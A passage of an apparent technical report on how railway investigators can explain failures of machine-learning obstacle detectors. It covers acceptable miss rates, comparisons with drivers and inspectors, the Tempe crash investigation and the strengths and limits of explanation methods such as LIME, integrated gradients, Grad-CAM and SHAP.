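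A condition shared by both of the fleet's misses may be a coincidence, especially if investigators check many conditions. If 5% of encounters happen at dusk, the chance that both misses would happen at dusk by coincidence is one in 400. But investigators may also check for rain, curves, tunnels, low sun and dozens of other conditions. With 50 conditions, each as common as dusk and unrelated to the others, there is a 12% chance that at least one will match both misses by coincidence. Investigators should therefore treat dusk as a hypothesis and test it by running the frozen detector on stored images from many other encounters at dusk.

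The root-cause argument is also stronger for the whole train than for the detector. Even if a miss had no cause that anyone could usefully correct in the model, investigators can still ask why nothing else prevented the collision. A laser scanner, a fence or a lower speed limit might have prevented it, and EPSF explicitly includes missing barriers among the things to look for.

Investigators may have to report that they found nothing wrong with the detector beyond its accepted error rate. They should reach that conclusion only after checking for hardware faults, coding faults and shared conditions, because it could otherwise excuse almost any single miss.

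### What error rate to accept

Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues at the train manufacturer Alstom write in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI models typically aim for 80 to 99% accuracy, which falls short of the hazard rates that safety integrity levels require. *Can we reconcile safety objectives with machine learning performances?* reaches a similar conclusion from one railway and one automotive example. However, accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct, while a hazard rate is the number of hazards per hour, so comparing them requires an estimate of how often the train meets an obstacle.

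Targets for obstacle detection also differ widely. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, found proposals ranging from SIL 1 to, in exceptional cases, SIL 3. The German research project safe.trAIn considers a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate, meaning one failure in every hundred times the function is needed. A simple estimate based on human error gives 10⁻³ per hour. At two encounters a day, the rate in the freight train example, these targets translate as follows:

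| Target | As stated | Equivalent number of misses |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 3, upper limit | 10⁻⁷ per hour | 1 in 830,000 encounters |
| SIL 1, upper limit | 10⁻⁵ per hour | 1 in 8,300 encounters |
| safe.trAIn | 1% on demand | 1 in 100 encounters |
| Simple human error estimate | 10⁻³ per hour | 1 in 83 encounters |

A detector that misses one obstacle in 10,000 is a hundred times better than the safe.trAIn target requires, but its miss rate is about 80 times too high for SIL 3. Whether the miss at dusk was within the accepted rate therefore depends heavily on which target the authority accepted. The safety case should state that target as a number of misses per encounter, so that investigators can compare it with the miss rate in service.

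### Comparison with train drivers

Applicants who justify a detector by comparison need a proven system to compare it with. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) argues that a human driver can serve as this reference, provided the functions, interfaces and conditions of use are similar. The detector would then have to perform at least as well as a driver, but nobody knows exactly how well drivers perform.

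Tagiew and Balaji published 711 measurements from 43 qualified drivers in two simulators. The drivers sounded the horn when they saw an orange or brown cube by or on the track, and the researchers recorded their reaction time and distance from the cube. The published data omit the number of cubes the drivers missed, the figure a safety case most needs. The drivers also met obstacles far more often than they would in service, so they were probably more alert.

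*Analysing Railway Accidents* (Lahneche, Haag and colleagues, 2024) estimates from accident records how often drivers prevent a collision. Operators record collisions but seldom record obstacles that a driver avoided, so the total number of obstacles is unknown. It assumes that obstacles are equally common everywhere and that drivers can never stop in time at night or on curves. Under these assumptions, the collision rate at night and on curves equals the rate at which obstacles appear.

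In the European region the researchers studied, trains did 41.55% of their running in daylight on straight track, but only 33.72% of the 611 usable accidents happened there. They calculated from this difference that drivers avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility (95% confidence interval 16 to 40%) and 12% overall.

The confidence interval does not cover errors in the study's assumptions. The study counted track as curved if its radius was below 10 kilometres, but a bend of that radius moves the track sideways by only about 12.5 metres over 500 metres. Drivers can probably see far enough on many such bends to avoid some collisions, which would make the 28% figure too low. The figure would be too high if animals or fallen branches are more common on the track at night.

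Even if the figure is right, it does not mean that drivers overlook 72% of obstacles, because a driver can see an obstacle and still be too close to stop. In German field tests cited by Tagiew and Balaji, drivers typically saw a person from 240 metres in daylight and from less than 60 metres at night. A train braking from 120 km/h at one metre per second squared needs about 556 metres to stop. A detector could match the drivers' collision record while missing people any driver would have seen, so a fair comparison has to measure detection separately from stopping. The German standards body DIN (2025) has since published a specification on human driving performance as a basis for specifying AI in automatic train operation.

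### Comparison with maintenance inspectors

A direct comparison is more practical in a workshop, where a person and a machine can inspect the same train. Walter and Hegemann (2024), in *Safety Considerations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Train Maintenance*, describe Deutsche Bahn's plans for a robot that would photograph the underside of high-speed trains and software that would check the images for cracks, tears and other defects. Walter and Hegemann knew of no comparable system that had replaced manual inspection, so they had none to use as a reference.

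One proposal is a shadow experiment, in which the robot and a worker carry out the same inspections over a set period. Under the GAME principle, the robot should be at least as safe as the worker. The experiment needs an independent record of the true defects, because comparing the two only with each other would leave out any defect that both missed.

Walter and Hegemann also ask whether the machine may make up for a defect it misses by finding one that the worker missed. Suppose that, out of 40 defects, the worker misses four loose panels and the machine misses four cracked brake parts. The totals are equal, but replacing the worker with the machine would reduce safety. They raise the option of allowing offsetting only between functions with the same safety integrity level, but leave the method to future research.

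Serious defects are also rare. If one inspection in 1,000 reveals a serious defect, 5,000 parallel inspections would reveal about five. A machine that found all five could still be missing up to 45% of such defects, at 95% confidence. Engineers can create more cases by damaging parts deliberately or attaching foreign objects, but inspectors who find several planted defects in a week may start to look harder than usual. The machine would then face a stricter standard than everyday inspection.

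## What it means to explain an output, and to whom

If a replay shows that a learned component failed, EPSF expects investigators to explain the failure. For the missed person at dusk, they would have to say why the detector reported "no obstacle" instead of "human". EPSF calls this local explicability, meaning that someone can explain one output to the people who must judge it. Those people work for railway companies, EPSF and BEA-TT, and differ in what they know about machine learning and how quickly they need an answer.

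### Explicability and related properties

EPSF draws on *Quelle transparence pour les algorithmes d'apprentissage machine ?* (Pégny and Ibnouhsein, 2018), which separates several properties that people often group as "transparency". The paper calls an algorithm intelligible if its designer can understand how it works and check that it has the desired properties. It calls an algorithm explicable if someone can give all its users, whatever their education, a clear enough view of it for informed use. An algorithm must be intelligible before it can be explicable, because explaining it requires understanding it. Accident investigators fall between designers and users, since they usually know more than the public and less than the designer.

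Other fields use the words differently. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a report for European aviation, warn that "explainability" and "interpretability" have many meanings, some of which conflict. An applicant who promises an "explainable" detector could therefore mean any of these:

| Property | What it allows | What may remain unknown after a missed person |
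|---|---|---|
| Open code | Anyone can read the program | What the trained parameters do with this image |
| Interpretability of the whole model | People can understand in general how the model turns images into categories | What decided this particular case |
| Traceability of development | Investigators can follow the design choices, data and training runs behind the model | How those choices led to this output |
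| Auditability | People with suitable skills and tools can examine the component and judge its outputs critically | The cause, if the available tools cannot find it |
| Local explicability | Someone can explain this output to the people who must judge it | How the model treats other images |

Pégny and Ibnouhsein argue that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for transparency. An image detector's code would look almost the same if its parameters were badly wrong. Investigators can also study a manufacturer's unpublished code in confidence.

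Traceability does more to help an investigation. EPSF asks applicants to describe the model's architecture and why they chose it, partly so that the information is available for feedback. If the records show that only 200 of 100,000 training images contained people at dusk, investigators have a hypothesis to test.

Pégny and Ibnouhsein point out that a regression with hundreds of variables can be harder to interpret than a small neural network that carries out one logical operation. An image detector, however, combines a large network with an input of about a million numbers.

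### Explaining the whole model or one output

A global explanation describes how a model works in general, and a local explanation accounts for one output. For the obstacle detector, a global explanation might be that it relies mainly on upright shapes that stand out from the background. A local explanation might be that it reported "no obstacle" because the person's coat was almost as dark as the ballast behind it. Investigators could have a correct global explanation and still not know why the detector missed a person who was, for example, upright and clearly visible.

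Pégny and Ibnouhsein illustrate the difference with a benefits office. When an applicant asks why the office refused a payment, "This payment is for couples with more than two children" is enough. It gives the applicant something to contest without explaining administrative law in general. The office can answer this briefly because its procedure breaks down into smaller decisions that each make sense on their own. Pégny and Ibnouhsein call this explaining by extract.

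Investigators could give the same kind of answer for a detector built from written rules. If one rule excluded anything more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the track, and the detector missed a person standing 1.6 metres away, they could quote that rule without discussing the rest of the program.

Some models have exact rules that still make poor explanations. In one of Pégny and Ibnouhsein's invented examples, a bank refuses a loan because the square of the customer's age, multiplied by the customer's weight, exceeds a threshold. The customer can check the calculation but learns nothing from it. Deep networks for images are even harder to explain, because their intermediate results may not correspond to anything people have a word for. Investigators then have no short extract to quote, even if they have every parameter.

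### Reproducing an output without explaining it

Pégny and Ibnouhsein cite an example from the computer scientist Gilles Dowek: 12,345,679 × 36 = 444,444,444. Repeating the multiplication gives the same result but does not explain why every digit is a 4. A better explanation is that 12,345,679 × 9 = 111,111,111, and 36 is four times 9. Replaying a detector similarly reproduces its output without explaining it.

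Suppose a detector on a train misses a person, and a replay matches every score from the train. The person is in plain view, their coat contrasts with the background, and the detector recognises people in nearly all similar images. Investigators can check every multiplication and still may have no idea what was different about this image.

An output can also have a plausible explanation when nobody can reproduce it. Suppose the recorder was broken, so the event can't be replayed, but a technician finds dried mud over the part of the lens that faced the person. The mud is a plausible explanation for the miss. The Cambrian Coast investigation similarly found a probable cause without the original database.

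Reproducibility and explicability are therefore independent, which is why EPSF needs both R3 and R4, but they support each other. Pégny and Ibnouhsein warn against confusing explicability with producing plausible but false explanations, and a replay helps investigators tell the difference. If the original image is sharp where the mud should have been, the mud arrived later. Without that image, investigators can only show that mud like this could have hidden a person.

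### Requirement R4 and its three situations

R4, the requirement for skills and tools, applies to event analysis and to systems that help an operator decide. An applicant cannot meet it through model design alone, because a team with a machine learning specialist and a laboratory may be able to audit a component that a duty manager without either cannot.

EPSF describes three situations in which people have to judge an output:

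| Situation | Time available | What people need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| A specialist team analyses an event, or carries out monitoring or an audit | Enough for further studies, including by outside experts | Why the component gave this output |
| A team reacts immediately to an accident or incident | Short | Whether the component may be involved and poses a serious, imminent risk |
| An operator uses the component's output in service | Short | Whether to trust this output |

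Banque de France (2020) takes a similar view of algorithms in finance, where one explanation may be meant for a customer and another for compliance staff. Pégny and Ibnouhsein warn that several explanations of one algorithm could cause misunderstandings and even disputes over legal responsibility. On a railway, all explanations of an event should at least start from the same recorded image and output.

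In question Q4.1, EPSF asks what training the analysts and operators need to interpret an output. EPSF does not set a syllabus, but the three situations seem to call for quite different training.

**The specialist team** needs the fullest explanation, with enough evidence for another team to check it. EPSF expects the team to combine several skills, including machine learning. The team's railway investigators need enough training to challenge the machine-learning specialist, for instance by asking how many other explanations the specialist tried. The specialist has to learn how the train uses the output. Otherwise, they may spend weeks investigating a change of label from "human" to "rock" that made no difference to the braking.

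The urgent team can wait to find out why the detector produced its output. It first needs to compare that output with what was on the track and determine whether other trains could soon face the same conditions. If a detector misses a person at dusk, for example, other trains running the same version could face similar conditions the next evening. A reasonable suspicion may be enough to justify suspending all identical components, so the team has to see the images and outputs within hours, before anyone has built a replay laboratory. Its members need to practise with recorded incidents, including some in which the detector was right and the brakes failed.

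**The operator** needs an explanation short enough to use while working. For a system that inspects rails, this could be an image with the suspected crack marked and a confidence level. EPSF suggests teaching operators the system's limits and how to use any tools that help interpret its results. Operators should also practise on wrong outputs, because someone who has seen only correct ones has had no reason to disagree with the system. They also need to know what a confidence level means. If a well-calibrated system gives 90% confidence to each of 1,000 findings, about 100 of them are false alarms.

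### Does feedback require local explicability?

EPSF's argument can be set out as four premises:

1. Railways keep their systems safe partly by finding the causes of events.
2. If a learned component failed, finding the cause includes finding out why the model gave that output.
3. The people responsible for feedback can do this only if the output is explicable to them.
4. A system should enter service only if it can support feedback.

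It follows that a learned component used for safety must be locally explicable.

Few people in the sector would dispute that railways learn from causes. The rule that every system must support feedback is more of a policy choice. If a detector whose outputs can't be explained prevented many more collisions than drivers do, refusing it could lead to more deaths. EPSF could reply that the statistical evidence for such a detector might be wrong.

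EPSF allows the specialist team to call on outside skills and tools, so its own staff do not have to work out every explanation, but they must be able to judge the explanations they receive. If only the manufacturer can say why its detector failed, the authority has to trust the company whose product is under investigation.

The most doubtful step is the claim that investigators must find out why the model gave its output, because "why" can mean two things. It can mean how the parameters turned these pixels into "no obstacle", or it can mean which condition made the detector fail, such as a dark coat at dusk, which is a more modest question.

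Pégny and Ibnouhsein discuss a fatal crash in May 2016 involving a Tesla on autopilot. An audit found that the software could not distinguish the white side of a lorry trailer from a bright sky. They think the auditors probably compared similar images and did not need to understand the network's internal boundaries. They see a drawback in such an explanation: it traces the error to training but does not identify a part of the model that engineers could correct separately.

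EPSF's argument is convincing if the modest kind of explanation is enough. If the argument requires the demanding kind, a single investigation that found useful causes without such an explanation would be a counterexample.

### The Tempe investigation

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to NTSB's *Highway Accident Report*, the car was a modified Volvo with an experimental driving system developed by Uber. NTSB, the US National Transportation Safety Board, obtained the system's data from Uber, along with a playback of what the sensors had recorded. The investigators used these to reconstruct how the system had labelled the woman and where it expected her to go:

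| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
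| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The data showed that the car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the collision, which ruled out the simplest explanation, a failure to detect her. But the car never labelled her as a pedestrian. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the changing labels mattered so much because the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path whenever the label changed. It kept losing the evidence that the pedestrian was moving steadily across the road. It also treated unknown objects as stationary and did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

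Predicting the woman's path correctly mattered more than labelling her correctly. When the software first labelled her a bicycle, the car was just under 50 metres away, travelling at 72 km/h. Ignoring any delay, it could have stopped in about 42 metres within the system's own braking limits. A correct prediction of her path would therefore have left room to stop, even with the wrong label.

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when stopping in time would have required harder braking than its design allowed. It then suppressed braking for one second, because Uber was worried about false alarms. After that second, it still would not brake fully if this could only reduce the force of the collision. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown instead, and the car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h.

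Whenever Uber's system was driving, it also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

NTSB found all these design causes without explaining why the system labelled her a "vehicle" at one moment and "other" at the next. It says the system never labelled her a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk. That explains the wrong predicted path better than the wrong label, because NTSB also describes how the system could predict a path for someone away from a crosswalk whom it recognised as a pedestrian.

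Tempe is therefore a counterexample to the demanding version of EPSF's argument. Investigators learned a great deal without knowing how the classifier had reached its labels, because the car had logged those labels and its predicted paths as well as its final actions, and because much of the problem was in how the software used the labels. In EPSF's hypothetical train, the label leads almost directly to braking or acceleration, so investigators would have fewer design decisions to examine after the label and would have to look more closely at the model.

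Without knowing what caused the labels, nobody could say how often the classifier would mislabel other people pushing bicycles. Uber later ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of its software and reported that this version labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact. The new version kept the tracking history but also contained other changes, so the test does not show which change corrected the label.

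The investigators depended heavily on the companies involved. NTSB's vehicle automation group consisted of its own investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's automated driving group and a technical adviser from Volvo. This gave NTSB access to the expertise it needed, but R4 also requires enough independent skill to question the answers.

### A snake on the rails

A much simpler explanation was enough in a British case in 2026. Railway Pro's *AI mistook a snake for a rail defect* reports that an automated inspection system on a London North Eastern Railway (LNER) train flagged a possible track defect. The saved image showed a snake crossing the rails. The false alarm disrupted no services.

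This is EPSF's third situation, in which the system advises and a person decides. Anyone who saw the image could reject the finding, even without training in machine learning. The image does not prove which feature misled the model, although a long, thin shape across a rail could plausibly resemble a crack. Maintenance staff could decide from the image whether to send someone to repair the rail, without knowing what had misled the model.

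The same arrangement helps with correct findings. LNER's account of its inspection technology includes an image of a rail head with the suspect area circled in red. The system also found a minor fault near Retford in early 2026, and engineers repaired it overnight without delaying any trains. A marked image shows staff where to look, and they often need no other explanation before checking the rail themselves.

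If the system missed a crack, there would be no marked image. If a train later derailed on that crack, a specialist team would have to find the old image and work out why the system had not marked it.

### The comparison with human drivers

Train drivers cannot fully explain their errors either. A driver who passes a red signal may honestly say "I just didn't see it", and nobody can inspect the driver's brain to find out why. Railways have learned from such events for more than a century, so asking more of a model may seem unfair. Pégny and Ibnouhsein mention researchers who suggest that some AI decisions may resemble human instinct and be impossible to explain in words.

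A person's own account can be unreliable, as the Tempe crash shows. The car's human operator was supposed to watch the road and intervene. According to NTSB's preliminary report, she told investigators that she had been monitoring the driving system's interface and had not used either of her phones until after the crash. In its final report, NTSB found from her phone records that she had been streaming a television show. Video showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds.

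But investigators did not need her to explain herself, because they had the video, the phone records and general knowledge about people. The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. Investigators have no comparable knowledge about a newly trained detector, whose errors may not resemble those of people or even of the previous version.

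If 200 trains carry the same frozen model, all 200 have the same weakness, whereas one driver's lapse does not mean that every other driver will make the same mistake at the same place. It is therefore more urgent to find out what triggers a model's error than a driver's.

A model is, however, much easier to test than a driver. Investigators can show it the image from the fatal accident with a lighter coat or a brighter sky, whereas a driver who repeats the journey already knows what to look for. The comparison with drivers is a fair objection to demanding a complete account of a model's inner workings, but a weaker objection to asking which conditions make the model fail, because investigators already ask that about drivers and can answer it better for a model.

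## How far explanation methods can be trusted in an investigation

In slides for a 2022 conference, Boucault and colleagues illustrated machine learning with a husky and a wolf. The best-known version of this example is in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), where researchers deliberately trained a classifier to tell the two animals apart by the background.

Researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on only 20 images, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further images, it labelled an image "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers then showed ten of its labelled images to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight labels were right, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. Ten students trusted the classifier,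 and 12 mentioned the snow or background as something it might be using. After the students saw which parts of each image had most affected the label, only three still trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the background.

These explanations came from LIME, which makes many altered copies of an image, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. The explanations clearly helped the students. But the researchers knew what a correct explanation looked like because they had planted the flaw themselves, whereas accident investigators have no known answer to check an explanation against.

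LIME is a post-hoc method, meaning it is applied to a model that is already trained. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues report that the railway industry already uses such methods on models that recognise lineside signals and wheel defects, and they mention incident investigation as a new use. They warn that the result is a representation of the model's reasoning, "not the reality".

To compare the methods, suppose again that the obstacle detector missed a person in a dark coat at dusk, and that a lamp beside the track caused glare in the image. An exact replay gives a "human" score of 0.31, below the braking threshold of 0.6.

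### Gradient maps and integrated gradients

A gradient map shows how much the "human" score would change if each pixel became very slightly brighter. Investigators usually view it as a heat map laid over the image. The map covers only tiny changes, so a person's coat hardly appears in it if a slightly lighter coat would have made no difference, even if a much lighter one would have triggered the brakes.

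Integrated gradients deal with this by adding up the gradients along a path from a chosen baseline image to the recorded one. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the formula, which for pixel *j* is:

*IG*ⱼ = (*x*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*S*(*b* + *α*(*x* − *b*)) / ∂*x*ⱼ] d*α*

- *x* is the recorded image, and *x*ⱼ is the value of one pixel in it.
- *b* is the baseline, which represents missing information and is often a black image.
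- *α* runs from 0 to 1, so *b* + *α*(*x* − *b*) gradually changes from the baseline into the recorded image.
- *S* is the "human" score, and the fraction in square brackets is its gradient for pixel *j* at each stage.

The values for all the pixels add up to *S*(*x*) − *S*(*b*), the difference between the scores for the two images.

A black baseline is a poor choice for this accident. If a pixel on the coat is black, *x*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ is zero, so the pixel gets a value of zero however much the detector depends on it. The map would be blank over the coat, the area that most interests investigators.

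*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proposes using a version of the same medical image that looks clinically normal as the baseline. On three data sets, this gave more localised and clinically relevant maps than conventional baselines. The railway equivalent would be the same stretch of track without the person. If the "human" score was 0.02 without the person and 0.31 with them, the map would divide the difference of 0.29 across the image. Investigators would learn which parts of the person the detector had responded to, but not what had kept the score below 0.6.

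### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, where the network has reduced the image to a set of coarse grids. It weights each grid by how strongly it affects the "human" score, adds them up and keeps the positive values. The result is a smooth patch over the region that raised the score.

The patch can be too coarse to be useful. If the last layer divides a 640-by-640 image into a 20-by-20 grid, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. In the earlier example, a person 300 metres away was 7 pixels high, so Grad-CAM could not separate the person from the surrounding ballast. Because Grad-CAM discards negative values, it also leaves out anything that lowered the "human" score, such as the glare.

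### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a total among several players according to what each contributes. Suppose investigators can run the detector with and without the glare, and with a light or a dark coat, and get these invented "human" scores:

| | Without glare | With glare |
|---|---|---|
| Light coat | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Dark coat | 0.74 | 0.31 |

Together, the two conditions lower the score by 0.62. Glare lowers the score by 0.23 if the coat is light and by 0.43 if the coat is dark, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.33. The same calculation gives 0.29 for the coat. The table shows that the train would have braked if either condition had been absent, but the Shapley values do not.

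Testing every combination of two conditions takes only four runs of the detector, but 100 image regions have more than 10³⁰ combinations. SHAP, the usual software for this method, therefore tests only a sample. It also has to fill in the regions it hides, so the detector runs on images that no camera would produce. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues add that SHAP is likely to misrepresent a model when its inputs are correlated. On a railway, darkness and lit lamps nearly always occur together, so a calculation that treats them as independent will include combinations that rarely occur.

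### Training examples and concepts

Investigators can also try to trace an output back to the training data. Influence methods estimate how the "human" score would change if the model had been trained without a particular image. They might reveal a group of dark figures wrongly labelled "no obstacle". But they can only rank images that are in the database, and the detector may have missed the person because the database had too few images of people at dusk. The estimates are also approximate. To check one, engineers have to retrain several models with and without the suspect images, because two training runs can differ even when the data are the same.

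Concept-based methods look for patterns inside the network that correspond to something people can name. *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025) applied such methods to pictures of people near railway tracks. For a person walking on the tracks, one explanation consisted of snippets from other pictures, all showing people standing on the tracks. This could mean the model had recognised a person on the tracks but ignored what they were doing. For the missed person, such snippets might show that the detector had grouped the dark coat with signal posts. However, whoever looks at the snippets has to guess what they have in common, and may guess wrongly.

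People may also overlook a flaw that the snippets reveal. In *When more precision is worse* (2026), a study with funding from the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research, participants did not seem to care whether an explanation indicated that the model had used the background. This is almost the opposite of the husky result, perhaps because the students in the husky experiment knew about machine learning and had seen two mistakes that pointed to the snow. Giving railway staff explanations therefore meets R4, EPSF's requirement for skills and tools, only if they also learn what a bad explanation looks like.

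### Tests with randomised networks

A heat map that highlights the person may only be tracing outlines in the image, however convincing it looks. Adebayo and colleagues devised two tests for this in 2018. In one, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on the learning should change. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Since these labels were meaningless, the network's maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

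Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which ignores negative gradients, and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM, failed. In the test with random parameters, their maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network the researchers randomised. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After the researchers randomised several layers, the outline of a bird was still visible, but the positive and negative values no longer matched the original map. An investigator who saw only the picture could have mistaken it for a real explanation.

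*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) repeated the tests on three object detectors with four explanation methods. It scored each combination by how much the saliency maps changed when the detector's parameters were randomised. EfficientDet-D0 scored 7 with every method, and a second detector scored 5 with every method. Faster R-CNN scored 5 with two versions of integrated gradients but only 1 with two versions of Guided Backpropagation. The choice of detector therefore affected the scores more than the choice of method. The scores are a rough guide because they came from visual inspection of only 15 detections.

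Whether a method passes the randomisation test also depends on the images used. Guided Backpropagation passed in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), which used pictures that each contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. A method's published results are therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on a particular railway detector. Investigators can run the test themselves by randomising a copy of the detector and making a new map of the accident image. If the new map still outlines the person, they should not use the method's map as evidence about the trained model.

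### Disagreement and manipulation

Different methods can highlight different parts of the same image. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compared several kinds of heat map with occlusion maps, which show how much the score changes when each patch of the image is covered. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation with the occlusion maps was 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, where 1 means the same order of importance and 0 means no relationship. Guided Grad-CAM had the highest correlation but later failed both randomisation tests, so a method can do relatively well on one measure of quality and badly on another.

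Saliency maps sometimes differ because they concern different questions, such as "Why did the detector report no obstacle?" and "Why did it report no obstacle instead of a human?" A map made for one question can mislead investigators about the other. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) tested ten methods on four types of network and found that the usual measures of quality do not distinguish between such questions. Investigators should therefore write down the question before they make a map.

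People can also deliberately make an explanation method produce misleading results. Adebayo and colleagues cite two studies that showed how to manipulate heat maps. An exact recording with a cryptographic hash protects investigators against a tampered image, but it does not stop a manufacturer from trying several methods and submitting the map that best suits its case, which seems a more likely problem. Investigators should make their own maps and ask the manufacturer for every map it made.

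### What the impossibility results rule out

Integrated gradients and SHAP are popular partly because they are complete and linear. Completeness means that the values they assign to the inputs add up to the difference between the recorded image's score and the baseline score. Linearity means that if a model adds up a separate effect for each input, each input's value depends only on its own effect. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that these properties do not make a method reliable for predicting what a model will do when its input changes.

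In the glare example, suppose brightness is the detector's only input, and its "human" score is 0.10 for a black image, 0.74 at normal brightness and 0.31 in the glare. With the black image as the baseline, integrated gradients attribute 0.31 − 0.10 = +0.21 to brightness. Reducing the brightness to normal would have raised the score to 0.74 and stopped the train, but an investigator could conclude from the positive value that brightness had helped the detector and that more light would have helped further.

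Bilodeau and colleagues showed that for any complete and linear attribution method, two sufficiently flexible models can have the same attributions but behave in opposite ways near the same input, so the attributions alone cannot distinguish them. The proof limits any test based on the attributions to *specificity* ≤ 1 − *sensitivity*. If a test correctly finds 80% of the cases in which a pixel matters, then for some models it will also raise a false alarm in at least 80% of the cases in which the pixel does not matter.

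This is a worst case, so the paper also reports tests on ordinary trained networks, using eight data sets. Each test changed one input by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions had predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods such as gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but were no better than guessing on images. Investigators therefore cannot rely on a heat map to predict what would have happened if the image had been different. The image tests changed only single pixels, so they leave open whether a heat map can find the right general area.

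*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a related limit: when inputs are correlated, no ranking of their importance can be at once faithful to each model, stable when engineers retrain the model, and complete. In a survey of 77 public data sets, the paper found unstable rankings in 68%. Averaging over at least 25 models makes the ranking stable but leaves equivalent inputs tied. Averaging would not help investigators, because the train carried one particular model. Repeated explanations of that frozen model are not affected by the instability, but the ranking can change when a manufacturer retrains the model. If glare drops from first to third place in the new ranking, that is not evidence that the new model copes better with glare.

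### Explaining something the detector did not report

Most explanation methods work best when the model has detected something. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) notes that methods based on hiding parts of an image are less informative when a classifier finds no tumour, because they work by locating the tumour. The same problem arises when a railway obstacle detector outputs "no obstacle".

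A heat map also cannot highlight something that is not in the image. Suppose the detector has learned that people usually cast a shadow on the ballast, and treats the lack of a shadow as a sign that the track is clear. At dusk a person may cast no shadow, so the detector may miss them. *What is Missing?* (2026) studies networks that draw conclusions from absence, and finds that standard counterfactual explanations, which look for a change that would reverse the output, are not well suited to them either. Investigators should therefore try adding things to the image as well as removing them.

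Investigators have the advantage of knowing where the person was, so they can examine what affected the "human" score at that spot, even though the detector reported nothing there. *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (2024) did this for objects that a detector had missed, and traced some misses to similar objects nearby and others to the surroundings. The surroundings can also contribute to a wrong label. In *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024), a detector labelled a horse as a bird, and the explanation pointed to both the horse's body and a tree outside the box around it.

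*PhaseWin* (2026) found that missed objects were the hardest errors to explain, but systematic searches for the most important image regions still gave much more informative maps than gradients or random masks. For objects with the wrong label, its faster search averaged 477 model runs per image, against 10,100 for an exhaustive step-by-step search, partly because it divided the image into 50 regions instead of 100. At 50 milliseconds a run, the faster search would take 24 seconds and the exhaustive one about eight minutes. Either is fast enough for one accident image, so investigators have little reason to choose a less informative method to save time.

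Explanations in ordinary language require particular caution. *VISLIX* (2025) includes generated explanations of a detector's errors and marks the obviously incorrect ones. For a missed dog, the text lists an object in front of it, its partly hidden body, dark lighting and the close-up view as possible reasons. All are plausible, but nobody could tell from the text which ones affected the detector. Newer language models may write better descriptions, but describing the image still doesn't test the detector.

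### Changing the recording and replaying it

The most direct way to find out whether glare caused the miss is to remove the glare from the recording and run the detector again, keeping everything else the same, including the detector's state. If the "human" score rises from 0.31 to 0.74, the investigators have observed what the detector does without the glare rather than inferring it from a heat map.

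Bilodeau and colleagues likewise recommend defining the question precisely, then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. In question Q4.3, EPSF asks whether people need reliable tools that are independent of the component. To test a detector on altered images, investigators need a working copy of it and a way to edit images, but no explanation software from the manufacturer.

A controlled replay could proceed as follows:

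1. Replay the original recording and confirm that it matches the train's outputs.
2. List the conditions to test and how to change each one, before looking at any results.
3. Change one condition in every frame that affects the decision, because a tracker may need several detections before the train brakes.
4. Make a sham edit that uses the same software but leaves the condition in place, for example by removing the glare and putting it back.
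5. Change the conditions in combination.
6. Repeat any successful change on recordings of other scenes.

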